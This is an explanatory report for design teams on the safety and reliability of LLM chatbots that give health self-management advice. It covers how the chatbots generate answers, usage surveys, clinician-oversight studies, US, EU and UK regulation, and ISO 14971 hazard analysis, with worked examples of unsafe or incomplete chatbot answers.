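# Large language model chatbots that give health self-management advice: safety and reliability for design teams

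## What a health self-management chatbot does and who uses it

Health self-management is what people do for their own health between or instead of appointments, such as watching symptoms, taking medicines, managing diet and exercising. A self-management chatbot gives the public advice on these things, and usually no clinician sees the advice before the user acts on it. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce writing.

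Health chatbots existed before language models. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes the earlier ones as mostly following scripted dialogue trees or matching a typed question against a fixed store of knowledge. A team could read every sentence these chatbots could produce before releasing them, which isn't possible with a language model because it generates its answers when users ask.

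### From a question to an answer

In a hypothetical case, a woman with type 2 diabetes measures her blood glucose before breakfast and sees 260 mg/dL (14.4 mmol/L), far above her usual readings. She types, "260 this morning, should I worry?" Her message doesn't mention diabetes, her medicines or how she feels. But the model receives much more than her message, because the software around it assembles one long document that ends with her question.

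The document opens with the company's standing instructions on tone, scope and when to urge medical care. Users normally never see these, but they can often add their own. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the first version of ChatGPT's health feature, in which people could tell the chatbot what to focus on and which sensitive topics to avoid. This option is considerate, but a user's past request not to hear about complications may change the answer to a later question.

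Memory comes next, meaning notes that the product saves from earlier conversations and feeds into later ones. If she mentioned in March that she was taking steroid tablets, which raise blood glucose, the product may add that note to her current conversation. It may also keep adding the note long after she has finished the course.

Connected records are data that a user lets the product fetch from other services. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Apple Health, supported US provider portals, the clinic chain One Medical and the lab-testing company Function Health. A user's records might include her last few glucose tests and a medication list. They might also be wrong. OpenAI warns that a medicine can stay on the list after the user has stopped taking it. ChatGPT uses the records when they seem relevant and the user's settings allow it. If ChatGPT leaves them out, the user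 can type "@Health" to include them.

At the July 2026 release, ChatGPT showed a permission prompt before using connected data, unless the user had switched the prompts off. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". That option is one step more permissive on the menu than "Allow read actions", so a new user who keeps the default probably sees no prompt before the chatbot reads her records.

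Finally, the product may run a web search and paste passages from the results into the document before the model writes its answer.

### How the model writes, and how it goes wrong

In-Mind's *Benefits and risks of asking AI for health advice* explains that the model analyses the input and predicts which words are likely to come next, using patterns from its training. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. In an example with invented numbers, after "A fasting reading of 260 is", the token "high" might get 70% and "above" 20%, with thousands of others sharing the rest.

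No step in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. Training makes true continuations likely on topics that the training text covered often and well, so these systems get much right. On topics with thin coverage, such as an unusual pair of medicines or the exact figure in a leaflet, the most likely continuation can be false. A fluent statement that is false or has no source is called a hallucination. A wrong dose reads as smoothly as a right one, so the user can't tell from the wording that it is wrong.

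Search results and records help reduce hallucinations because the model can copy the correct figure from them, but it can still misread or overlook a passage. Even without hallucinating, a chatbot may give dangerous advice if it accurately repeats an outdated medication list.

The same question can also get different answers, for several reasons that a team needs to distinguish. Software commonly picks tokens with some randomness, so even an identical document can lead to two answers. Two users rarely have identical documents, because their memories and records differ. They may also have different models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), most paid plans have used GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats since October, while free users and those on the cheap Go plan get GPT-6 Luna.

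People describe the same symptoms differently. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that two participants in an Oxford experiment gave a chatbot the same scenario, which involved a life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that person to the emergency room. The other left the phrase out, and the chatbot advised taking aspirin and staying home.

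One good answer is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable. *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* put 50 questions about diabetic eye disease to six chatbots in April 2026. It asked each question once, in a new chat, and did not measure how much the answers varied when a question was repeated. Asking once is a reasonable way to compare products, but it can miss many errors that appear only sometimes. For illustration, suppose a chatbot leaves out a vital warning one time in ten. A single run will look fine 90% of the time, and ten runs will all look fine about 35% of the time.

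### Three kinds of product

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, which they may also use for unrelated tasks like writing a cover letter. Some of these assistants now have a health feature that lets users connect their records and view them. Other chatbots are built only for health, such as the Health AI assistant on Amazon's website and app.

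Designers of a dedicated health app can assume more than designers of a general assistant, because they can ask about conditions and medicines at sign-up and treat every message as a health message. A general assistant first has to detect that a request for a marathon plan or a fasting schedule is a health question, and its designers may know nothing about the person asking.

Health in ChatGPT shows how hard the middle position is. OpenAI launched it to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026 as a separate space with its own memories. Health information never moved from that space into other chats, and ChatGPT suggested switching to it when someone raised a health matter in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI abandoned that arrangement six months later. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced the 23 July release to US adults on the web and iOS, reported that more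 than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access took place outside the dedicated space. A member of the product team told reporters that the separate space "really wasn't working", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation. The Health tab remains, mainly for connecting accounts and browsing records. On November 17, Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported plans to bring the feature to more platforms, and by November 24, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) described the Android version as a working product. That version reads wearable data through Google's Health Connect (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*). The expansion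 also covers the desktop app and "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, which can use the data to offer unprompted reminders and suggestions. All of this is available only to US users.

The 70% figure deserves more attention because it affects any team that plans its safeguards for one screen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users describe an emergency, 70 in the main chat and 30 in the health space, the same split as other health conversations. A check that runs only in the health space and catches 95% of emergencies there would catch 28 or 29. Perfecting that check would catch one or two more, while adding a check to the main chat that catches only 60% would catch 42 more.

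The 70% figure warrants caution because it comes from OpenAI itself and describes a limited group of testers, and the company gives neither the number of conversations nor its definition of "health-related". OpenAI's example is someone planning meals with a food allergy, so a good part of the 70% may be fairly low-risk. But a small omission in a recipe can harm a person with a food allergy, and I don't see how a team could tell which conversations are low-risk without looking at them all.

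Microsoft's Copilot Health, by contrast, keeps health conversations and data apart from the rest of Copilot. In Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers*, an executive presented this as a matter of safety and security. There are decent privacy reasons for the separation, but ordinary Copilot chats still need safeguards because people ask about their health there in very large numbers, as Microsoft's own researchers have shown.

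### Who asks, and what they ask

The best recent survey of the public is Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on responses from 3,488 US adults in late June 2026. From a list of eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, 34% of all adults picked at least one. In the detailed results, 51% of adults said they use chatbots for any purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026), so about two in three chatbot users use them for health-related reasons.

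| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To work out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To get information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To learn about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To understand lab results | 20% |
| To ask about something uncomfortable to discuss | 18% |
| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |

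The last row is the most worrying because roughly one adult in seven uses a chatbot at a point when bad advice can keep a sick person at home.

Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, and rises with income, from 28% in the lower tier to 48% in the upper. The people with the most long-term conditions and medicines therefore still use chatbots the least, but that may soon change. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults 45 and older and first-time users. In a YouGov survey, 8% of Americans said they turn to AI first for health information, compared with 24% for search engines and 22% for health professionals.

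Nearly all of the health users Pew surveyed found the information at least somewhat helpful, and 47% called it extremely or very helpful. These ratings measure satisfaction, so a user could give the same rating to a clear, friendly answer that was wrong.

OpenAI's own counts are much larger, as expected for a global product. The company counted over 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness in January 2026, and more than 300 million by July.

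Surveys record what people remember doing, but the main source on what they actually type is a Microsoft study, *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), since published in *Nature Health*. It covered a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026, excluding business and school accounts. Software removed names and other identifiers, a language model wrote a short summary of each conversation, and a classifier sorted the conversations into 12 categories that in-house clinician scientists had drawn up. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States.

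General health information was the largest category, at just over 40% of conversations. In nearly one in five conversations, users described their own symptoms, read their own test results or managed a condition. The true share of these personal conversations is probably higher, because the classifier labels a question like "what are the side effects of metformin" as general whether it comes from a student or a patient with a new prescription. A safeguard triggered only by the words "I" or "my" would also miss that patient, which is more serious than miscounting a conversation.

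The topics in the personal categories are typical of self-management. Of the symptom questions, 33% were about new or unexpected symptoms and 13% were requests to explain lab or imaging results. Medicines, supplements and treatments were the most common topic in questions about conditions, at 18.5%, and daily routines for chronic illness made up another 10%. In the fitness and lifestyle category, the most common topic was tailored meal plans and nutrition advice, at 27%.

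In one in seven of the symptom and condition conversations, the user was asking on behalf of someone else, such as a child, partner or ageing parent. This can cause problems when the chatbot is connected to the user's health records. A daughter who types her father's glucose reading into her usual chat may get an answer that draws on her own medication list. OpenAI intends its health connection for the user's own records and advises using a separate account or project for anyone else's.

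Questions about symptoms, conditions and emotions made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night. Symptom questions were the second most common category on phones, while academic work and medical paperwork were far more prominent on desktops. A team that reviews its product on large monitors during office hours therefore misses the conditions in which users are more likely to ask about symptoms.

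The study covers one product in one month, January, when people make resolutions about diet and exercise. A larger limitation is that the data contain only users' questions, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not see whether anyone then went to a doctor or got better.

### The case for these tools

People mostly turn to chatbots for practical reasons, such as speed, convenience and cost. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey of 5,660 US adults that the health-policy nonprofit ran with Gallup in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 71% wanted answers quickly, 42% wanted help outside normal business hours, 27% had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% had been unable to pay for one. Inability to pay was a reason for 32% of those earning under $24,000 a year and for 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. KFF, a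 health policy research organisation, found something similar in March 2026, when 19% named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI tools and 18% named the lack of a regular provider.

The argument from night-time hours is good, but one popular figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Those hours cover only nine of the day's 24, so even use around the clock would put 62.5% of conversations outside them, or about 73% if clinics close at weekends. The Copilot study is better evidence because it shows the mix of questions shifting towards symptoms and distress as the day goes on. Either way, the woman with the high reading may well be asking when nobody at her clinic can answer the phone.

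Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that chatbots' health advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. That seems the right comparison for people who have no doctor to call, but for people who use a chatbot instead of calling their doctor, the advice should be compared with the doctor's.

Enthusiasts and critics agree that chatbots are useful for preparing for appointments. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, discourages people from using chatbots to judge emergencies but recommends them just before or after a visit. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* criticises how ChatGPT Health judged urgency, but lists translating jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions among the low-stakes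 uses. In the West Health survey, 59% of users had researched a question with a chatbot before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. The chatbot had made 46% more confident in talking to a provider, by their own account, and 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier.

These benefits are self-reported, and nobody checked them against medical records. The same is true of the less favorable answers, in which 11% said the AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe and 14% said they had skipped a visit to a provider because of its advice. West Health estimates that this 14% represents roughly 14 million Americans, which seems inconsistent with its estimate that 66 million have ever used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Even 9 million is a lot of people skipping visits, and we can't know from the survey how many of those visits were needed.

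## How advising a patient differs from supporting a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives information or recommendations to a health professional, who decides what to do. The same language model can run a decision support tool and a self-management chatbot. Good results in clinics do not show that the model is safe for the public, because the two uses differ in many ways besides who the user is.

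| | Clinical decision support | Self-management chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the facts | A professional who has questioned the patient, plus the medical record | The user, mostly from memory, plus any records they have connected |
| Who can spot an error | Someone with medical training | The user, who often asked because they didn't know |
| Who acts | The professional, who prescribes, refers or waits | The user, often alone and straight away |
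| What examination is available | Physical examination, repeat tests, heart tracing | Whatever the user can see, feel or measure at home |
| Who is accountable | The professional and the clinic, with the developer's share in dispute | Largely unsettled |
| What record remains | Clinical notes, and often the software's advice and the response to it | A chat that the user's doctor may never see |

Accountability for generative AI is disputed even in clinics. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to make tech companies responsible for how these devices perform. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. When a patient uses a self-management chatbot, no doctor shares the blame, and the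 company has usually told the user not to rely on the answer for medical decisions.

### One potassium result, in the clinic and at home

A hypothetical 68-year-old man takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine that can raise potassium. A routine blood test shows his potassium at 5.8 mmol/L, above the usual upper limit of about 5. Very high potassium can stop the heart, but a reading can also be falsely high if blood cells burst in the sample tube.

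In the clinic, his doctor opens the result and a decision support tool flags his lisinopril. She sees that his potassium was 4.6 last year and that his kidney function has fallen since. She checks the lab's comment on the sample, phones him to ask what else he takes, and arranges a heart tracing and a repeat test. If the tool suggests stopping lisinopril, she may reject the suggestion because she knows the drug is also treating his heart failure.

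At home on a Friday evening, a patient sees his test result on the patient portal and types, "potassium 5.8, is that bad?" He doesn't mention his lisinopril, the ibuprofen he takes for his knee, or his salt substitute. Ibuprofen can strain the kidneys, and the salt substitute, which he thinks of as a healthy food, is mostly potassium chloride.

The chatbot could reassure him, and he might wait through the weekend while his potassium rises. It could also tell him that lisinopril raises potassium, and he might stop taking it. The statement about lisinopril is true and would do no harm on the doctor's screen. A team that grades answers only for accuracy would pass it in both the patient chatbot and the clinician's tool.

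A safe answer for the patient differs from a safe answer for the clinician. The chatbot should ask the patient how he feels and what else he takes, and tell him to speak to a clinician that day before changing his tablets. It should also list the symptoms that mean he should call an ambulance, such as fainting, marked weakness or an irregular heartbeat. Connected records could show his lisinopril prescription and kidney results, but they would probably not show that he uses a salt substitute, and no record can replace the heart tracing.

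If a patient ends up in hospital, the staff can read the doctor's reasoning in the patient's notes, but they will learn about the chatbot's advice only if the patient mentions it.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Professionals can safeguard decision support only if they notice when the software is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, the physician saw the answer from a system named CORA and the textbook and guideline passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. The study collected 736 pairs of answers from before and after physicians saw CORA's. The researchers did not plant any errors in CORA's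 answers.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which looks like a good trade.

Physicians did worse in the cases where a check matters, those where CORA was wrong. The published counts imply 92 such cases among the 736 decisions. In 48 of them, the physician had started with the right answer, and 31 kept it. In the other 44, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none finished with the right one. Physicians therefore ended up right in about a third of these cases. CORA alone would have scored 87.5% on all 736 decisions, higher than the physicians who were supposed to be checking it.

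Citations seem to have made physicians less wary of CORA's wrong answers. Among physicians whose first answer was right, only 8 of 23 kept it when they thought at least one passage supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so the true gap could be much smaller. The questions were also exam-style, whereas a doctor with a real patient can look again or order a test. Even so, a design team shouldn't assume that adding sources will help lay users catch errors when it didn't reliably help specialists.

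Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads what the clinician types into the medical record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician should review the decision. In an early study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

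In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool helped patients. In 2025 they assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without it. They followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The officers' notes and treatment plans did improve with the tool.

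Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. That is somewhat reassuring, but the trial was far too small to detect rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 71.6%. Since most of the advice was sound, the officers were probably discounting a lot that they should have followed.

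The experts also rated 4.2% of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At Penda, those 42 pieces of advice went to a clinician who had just seen the patient and could reject them. A self-management chatbot with the same error rate would give such advice directly to the patient. Clinician review is unreliable but still stops some errors, so without it the model or the rest of the product has to be better.

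### A chatbot that talks to patients under supervision

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is closer to a self-management chatbot because patients talk to it directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript.

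AMIE's list of possibilities included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. AMIE also produced management plans, which patients never saw. Raters who didn't know whether AMIE or a clinician had written each plan found AMIE's about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

A physician watched each of the 100 conversations live and could stop it if the patient was at risk. No physician had to, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, which would be alarming in a product with millions of users.

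The supervisors spoke up three times: once to clarify a patient's symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to clarify when a patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's output, which treated a past operation as upcoming. An unsupervised chatbot has to make the first two clarifications correctly without this help.

The clinic had also done much of the safety screening before patients started typing. Triage staff had decided that these patients didn't need emergency care. The study included only people with one main complaint, and excluded known pregnancies and mental health problems. It also excluded anyone who would have used a mobile phone, although people often ask about symptoms on their phones. Each patient had an appointment within days. The study is therefore decent evidence for using the model as a supervised intake tool, but much weaker evidence for offering it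 in an app store.

### The same case from a clinician, a caregiver and a patient

A general assistant may serve doctors and patients through the same text box. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond to each. They wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They paired each version with each of five questions, such as "What would you recommend for me?", and put every combination to 41 models three times, collecting 35,055 responses.

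The models changed their answers a great deal depending on who was asking. They advised consulting a professional in 95% of responses to patients and caregivers and 66% of responses to clinicians. Clinicians tended to get the kind of answer a colleague might give, with doses and an order in which to try things, while patients and caregivers got simpler and more hedged advice.

The clearest example is lisdexamfetamine, the only medicine with FDA approval for binge-eating disorder. Asked an open-ended question, the models recommended it in 92% of responses to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. Asked specifically about medicines, they recommended it at much closer rates of 91%, 83% and 79%. The models gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions to clinicians, against 4 of 265 to patients and caregivers.

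Part of this gap comes from how the researchers wrote the cases. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the patient's version named it in only seven. The term "binge-eating disorder" gives a model more reason to mention the medicine than a description of someone who can't stop eating. The researchers also queried the models directly, without the instructions, memory and search that a consumer product adds.

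The models' caution with patients is sensible, because lisdexamfetamine is a stimulant that the same models rated a poor choice for anorexia, bulimia and bipolar disorder. A person with bulimia can describe their eating in much the same words as a person with binge-eating disorder. A clinician has usually distinguished the two before asking about treatment, but a patient may be relying on the chatbot to do so. However, patients who don't know that a medicine exists can't ask their doctor about it. Naming the medicine, saying who shouldn't take it and leaving the dose to a prescriber seems better than not mentioning it.

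A team shouldn't leave this adjustment to the model. Flathers and colleagues point out that inferring a user's background from their writing is brittle and raises fairness concerns. A patient who pastes in a clinic letter may sound like a doctor and get an answer meant for one, including a dose. In a product for the public, the company's standing instructions should tell the model to treat every user as a possible patient, however technical the message.

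### How intended use decides the law

In US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Regulators infer intent from labels, advertising and product design, so a "not medical advice" disclaimer alone doesn't determine whether software is a medical device.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

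- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's results or a guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A self-management chatbot fails the third condition however good its answers are. The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the exemption still depends on whether software supports a professional's judgment, rather than replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can review the reasoning. It therefore relies on a check by the professional, which failed most of the time when CORA was wrong.

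Makers of consumer products look to other ways of staying outside device requirements. The Act also exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under its general wellness guidance, also revised in January 2026, the FDA takes a lenient view of low-risk products that link healthy habits to a lower risk of some chronic diseases. The agency also chooses not to enforce device requirements for certain low-risk apps, including ones that help patients manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment. Developers can script an app to stay within that limit, but a language model can exceed it with a single sentence that suggests a specific treatment.

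These routes matter commercially. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, and that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, said its generative AI wellness feature needed no premarket submission. When OpenAI launched its health feature in January, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which is both advice to users and a legal position.

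### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA set out a possible approach on 18 August 2026 in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not guidance and changes no rules. It ranks a product's functions on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence:

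- giving information without directing anyone
- directing someone towards an action
- taking action under a professional's supervision
- acting fully autonomously

Explaining what potassium does would rank lowest on this scale, and telling the man with the 5.8 reading to go to hospital would rank one step higher.

The scale doesn't fit self-management chatbots well. It ranks a tool that orders a repeat blood test under a doctor's supervision as more independent than a chatbot that tells a patient to stop a medicine, even though no professional is involved when the patient acts on that advice. The FDA partly makes up for this by treating patient-facing functions as potentially riskier. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong output.

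According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA also recognises that a conversation can begin with general information and become more directive. A team should therefore place its product on the scale according to the most directive answer the product can give, since judging by the typical answer will make it look safer than it is.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't say which functions count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

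The comment period closed on 19 October, and the FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but wants the word "device" to exclude software outside the legal definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The definition may matter more to a chatbot company than the ranking, because products outside it are not ranked.

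Patients and industry have also disagreed about what should happen once AI devices are in use. MedTech Dive found that, in feedback to the FDA, patients called for stronger reporting of problems, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies asked the agency to use its existing rules.

### Europe, the UK and state licence laws

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for professional decision support. Its Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into at least class IIa, whether a doctor or a patient reads the output. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require assessment by an outside body.

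The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Lawmakers have postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the medical device rules, which already apply.

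Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and are based on older EU directives. They also classify software by its intended purpose, but they have put much more software in the lowest class than current EU rules do, and makers in that class largely certify their own products. The same chatbot could therefore face light requirements in Great Britain and need an outside assessment in the EU.

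Some US states regulate how a chatbot presents itself. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using wording that implies a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A persona called "Nurse Amy" could violate this rule even if every answer were correct. Mental health rules go further in Illinois, which prohibits AI from providing therapy, and in Nevada, which prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

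### How one product claim changes the category

The table gives the likely result of three ways a company could describe the same meal-planning chatbot, though a regulator would look at the whole product before deciding.

| Claim | Likely position in the US | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| "Plans balanced meals you'll enjoy" | General wellness product, outside device regulation | Not a device |
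| "Plans meals that keep your potassium safe while you take lisinopril" | Device, with no decision support exemption because the user is a patient | Device, class IIa or higher |
| "Shows clinicians the guideline advice on diet for patients with high potassium" | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | Device, probably class IIa or higher |

The model and the recipes could be identical in all three. Replacing the first claim with the second in marketing copy may turn a wellness app into an unauthorised medical device, so whoever handles regulation should approve advertisements and app store descriptions as well as the product.

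Keeping the first claim doesn't fully protect the company either. The man with the potassium reading of 5.8 may ask the meal planner what he can eat, and it may reply with a low-potassium diet and a comment on his lisinopril. The team then has to restrict how the chatbot answers such questions or accept that it has built the second product.

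## Listing the ways advice can injure a user and ranking them

A chatbot designed to suggest dinners can put someone with high potassium in hospital. Medical device makers look for such cases before release by doing a hazard analysis. They list the ways the product can lead to injury, estimate how likely and serious each injury is, and decide what to do about it.

The usual method is ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), teams can also apply the process to products that aren't medical devices, so a wellness app team can use it too. The standard requires each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. In June, ISO (2026) added guidance on machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so chatbot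 teams have to adapt the general method themselves.

### How an answer becomes an injury

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, asked Google's Gemini "How can I quickly lower my blood pressure?" Its answer recommended potassium-rich foods. That is a reasonable tip for many people and a dangerous one for someone with chronic kidney disease, whose body may not clear the extra potassium. A hazard analysis of this answer would go roughly as follows:

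1. Describe what the product is for and how people will predictably misuse it. The team meant to offer general diet tips, but people will ask how to treat their blood pressure.
2. Name the hazard. The chatbot recommends more potassium to someone who can't clear it.
3. Write out the sequence of events. A man with kidney disease asks the question and doesn't mention his kidneys. The chatbot doesn't ask. He switches to a salt substitute and uses it for weeks.
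4. State the injury and its severity. Potassium builds up in his blood and disturbs his heart rhythm, which can kill him.
5. Estimate the probability of each event in the sequence.
6. Choose a control that breaks the sequence, such as a question about kidney disease before the tip.
7. Estimate the risk that remains with the control in place, and check whether the control has created a new hazard.

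The team should decide how much risk it will accept before it starts assessing the risks. ISO (2020) warns in its guidance on the standard that the results could otherwise influence the criteria. A team that already knows its product's risk estimates will be tempted to set the limit just above them.

Step 2 causes needless arguments about what counts as the hazard. The Johner Institute points out that when a software bug makes a program display the wrong medicine, the bug, the display and the medicine all fit ISO's definition of a hazard, "potential source of harm". For a chatbot, it seems simplest to describe the hazard as the advice together with the person it could injure. Hallucination, an outdated record and a question that nobody asked are then causes of the same hazard, and the team can look for a control that covers all of them.

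In step 5, teams tend to mistake the share of answers that are wrong, which is a failure rate, for an injury rate. Agarwal (2021), in *Avoiding ISO 14971 Mistakes*, explains that the probability of injury is the probability that someone ends up in a dangerous situation multiplied by the probability that the situation then injures them. A faulty glucose sensor endangers nobody until the insulin pump delivers the wrong amount, and even then the person may be fine.

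The multiplication also gives the wrong result if the team treats linked events as independent. People who don't know that kidney disease limits how much potassium they can safely eat are less likely to mention their disease when they ask, and probably more likely to follow the tip. So the team needs to know what share of the people who receive unsafe advice act on it, which may be larger than the share of users in general who act on advice.

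### Omission, delay and false alarm

Teams tend to list false statements first because they are the easiest errors to imagine. Draelos and colleagues found some alarming ones. For example, Gemini advised that a mother with herpes could express milk from the affected breast and bottle-feed it to her baby, although herpes is often fatal in infants.

Many of the other examples could injure a user through omission, though they contain nothing false. An answer about coping after a miscarriage covered physical care, grief and future pregnancies but left out when to go to an emergency department, which matters because tissue left in the womb can cause sepsis. An answer about a sudden change in bowel habits correctly listed diet, stress, travel and infection as causes but didn't mention cancer, so the user might reasonably have decided to wait. Omissions like these are hard to find afterwards because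 searching the logs for specific text, such as a dose, doesn't reveal a missing sentence.

A chatbot can also delay care by accepting the user's own explanation of a problem. When asked how to treat "pregnancy sciatica", GPT-4o gave advice on sciatica and didn't raise the possibility of preterm labour, which can also cause back pain. It also accepted without question that a child had swallowed a penny, although a button battery of about the same size would need urgent removal.

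False alarms hardly appear in this research. The physicians working with Draelos and colleagues could tag an answer as unsafe, wrong, incomplete, badly written or lacking questions about the patient, but they had no tag for an answer that frightened someone needlessly. Such an answer could lead the man with the potassium reading of 5.8 to stop his lisinopril. A parent may pay for an emergency visit over a harmless rash, and after two or three of those may ignore a warning about a real emergency. A design team has to add false alarms to its own list because the published error rates mostly leave them out.

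### What goes wrong in real conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) provide the best evidence on how often these failures happen in ordinary use, in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their entire ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these, 15,555 were about health, and they came from 754 people.

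Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview served as the LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. For each health answer, it scored how likely the answer was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be and how good the safeguards were, then gave an overall safety score from 1 to 7. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-scoring answer, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk.

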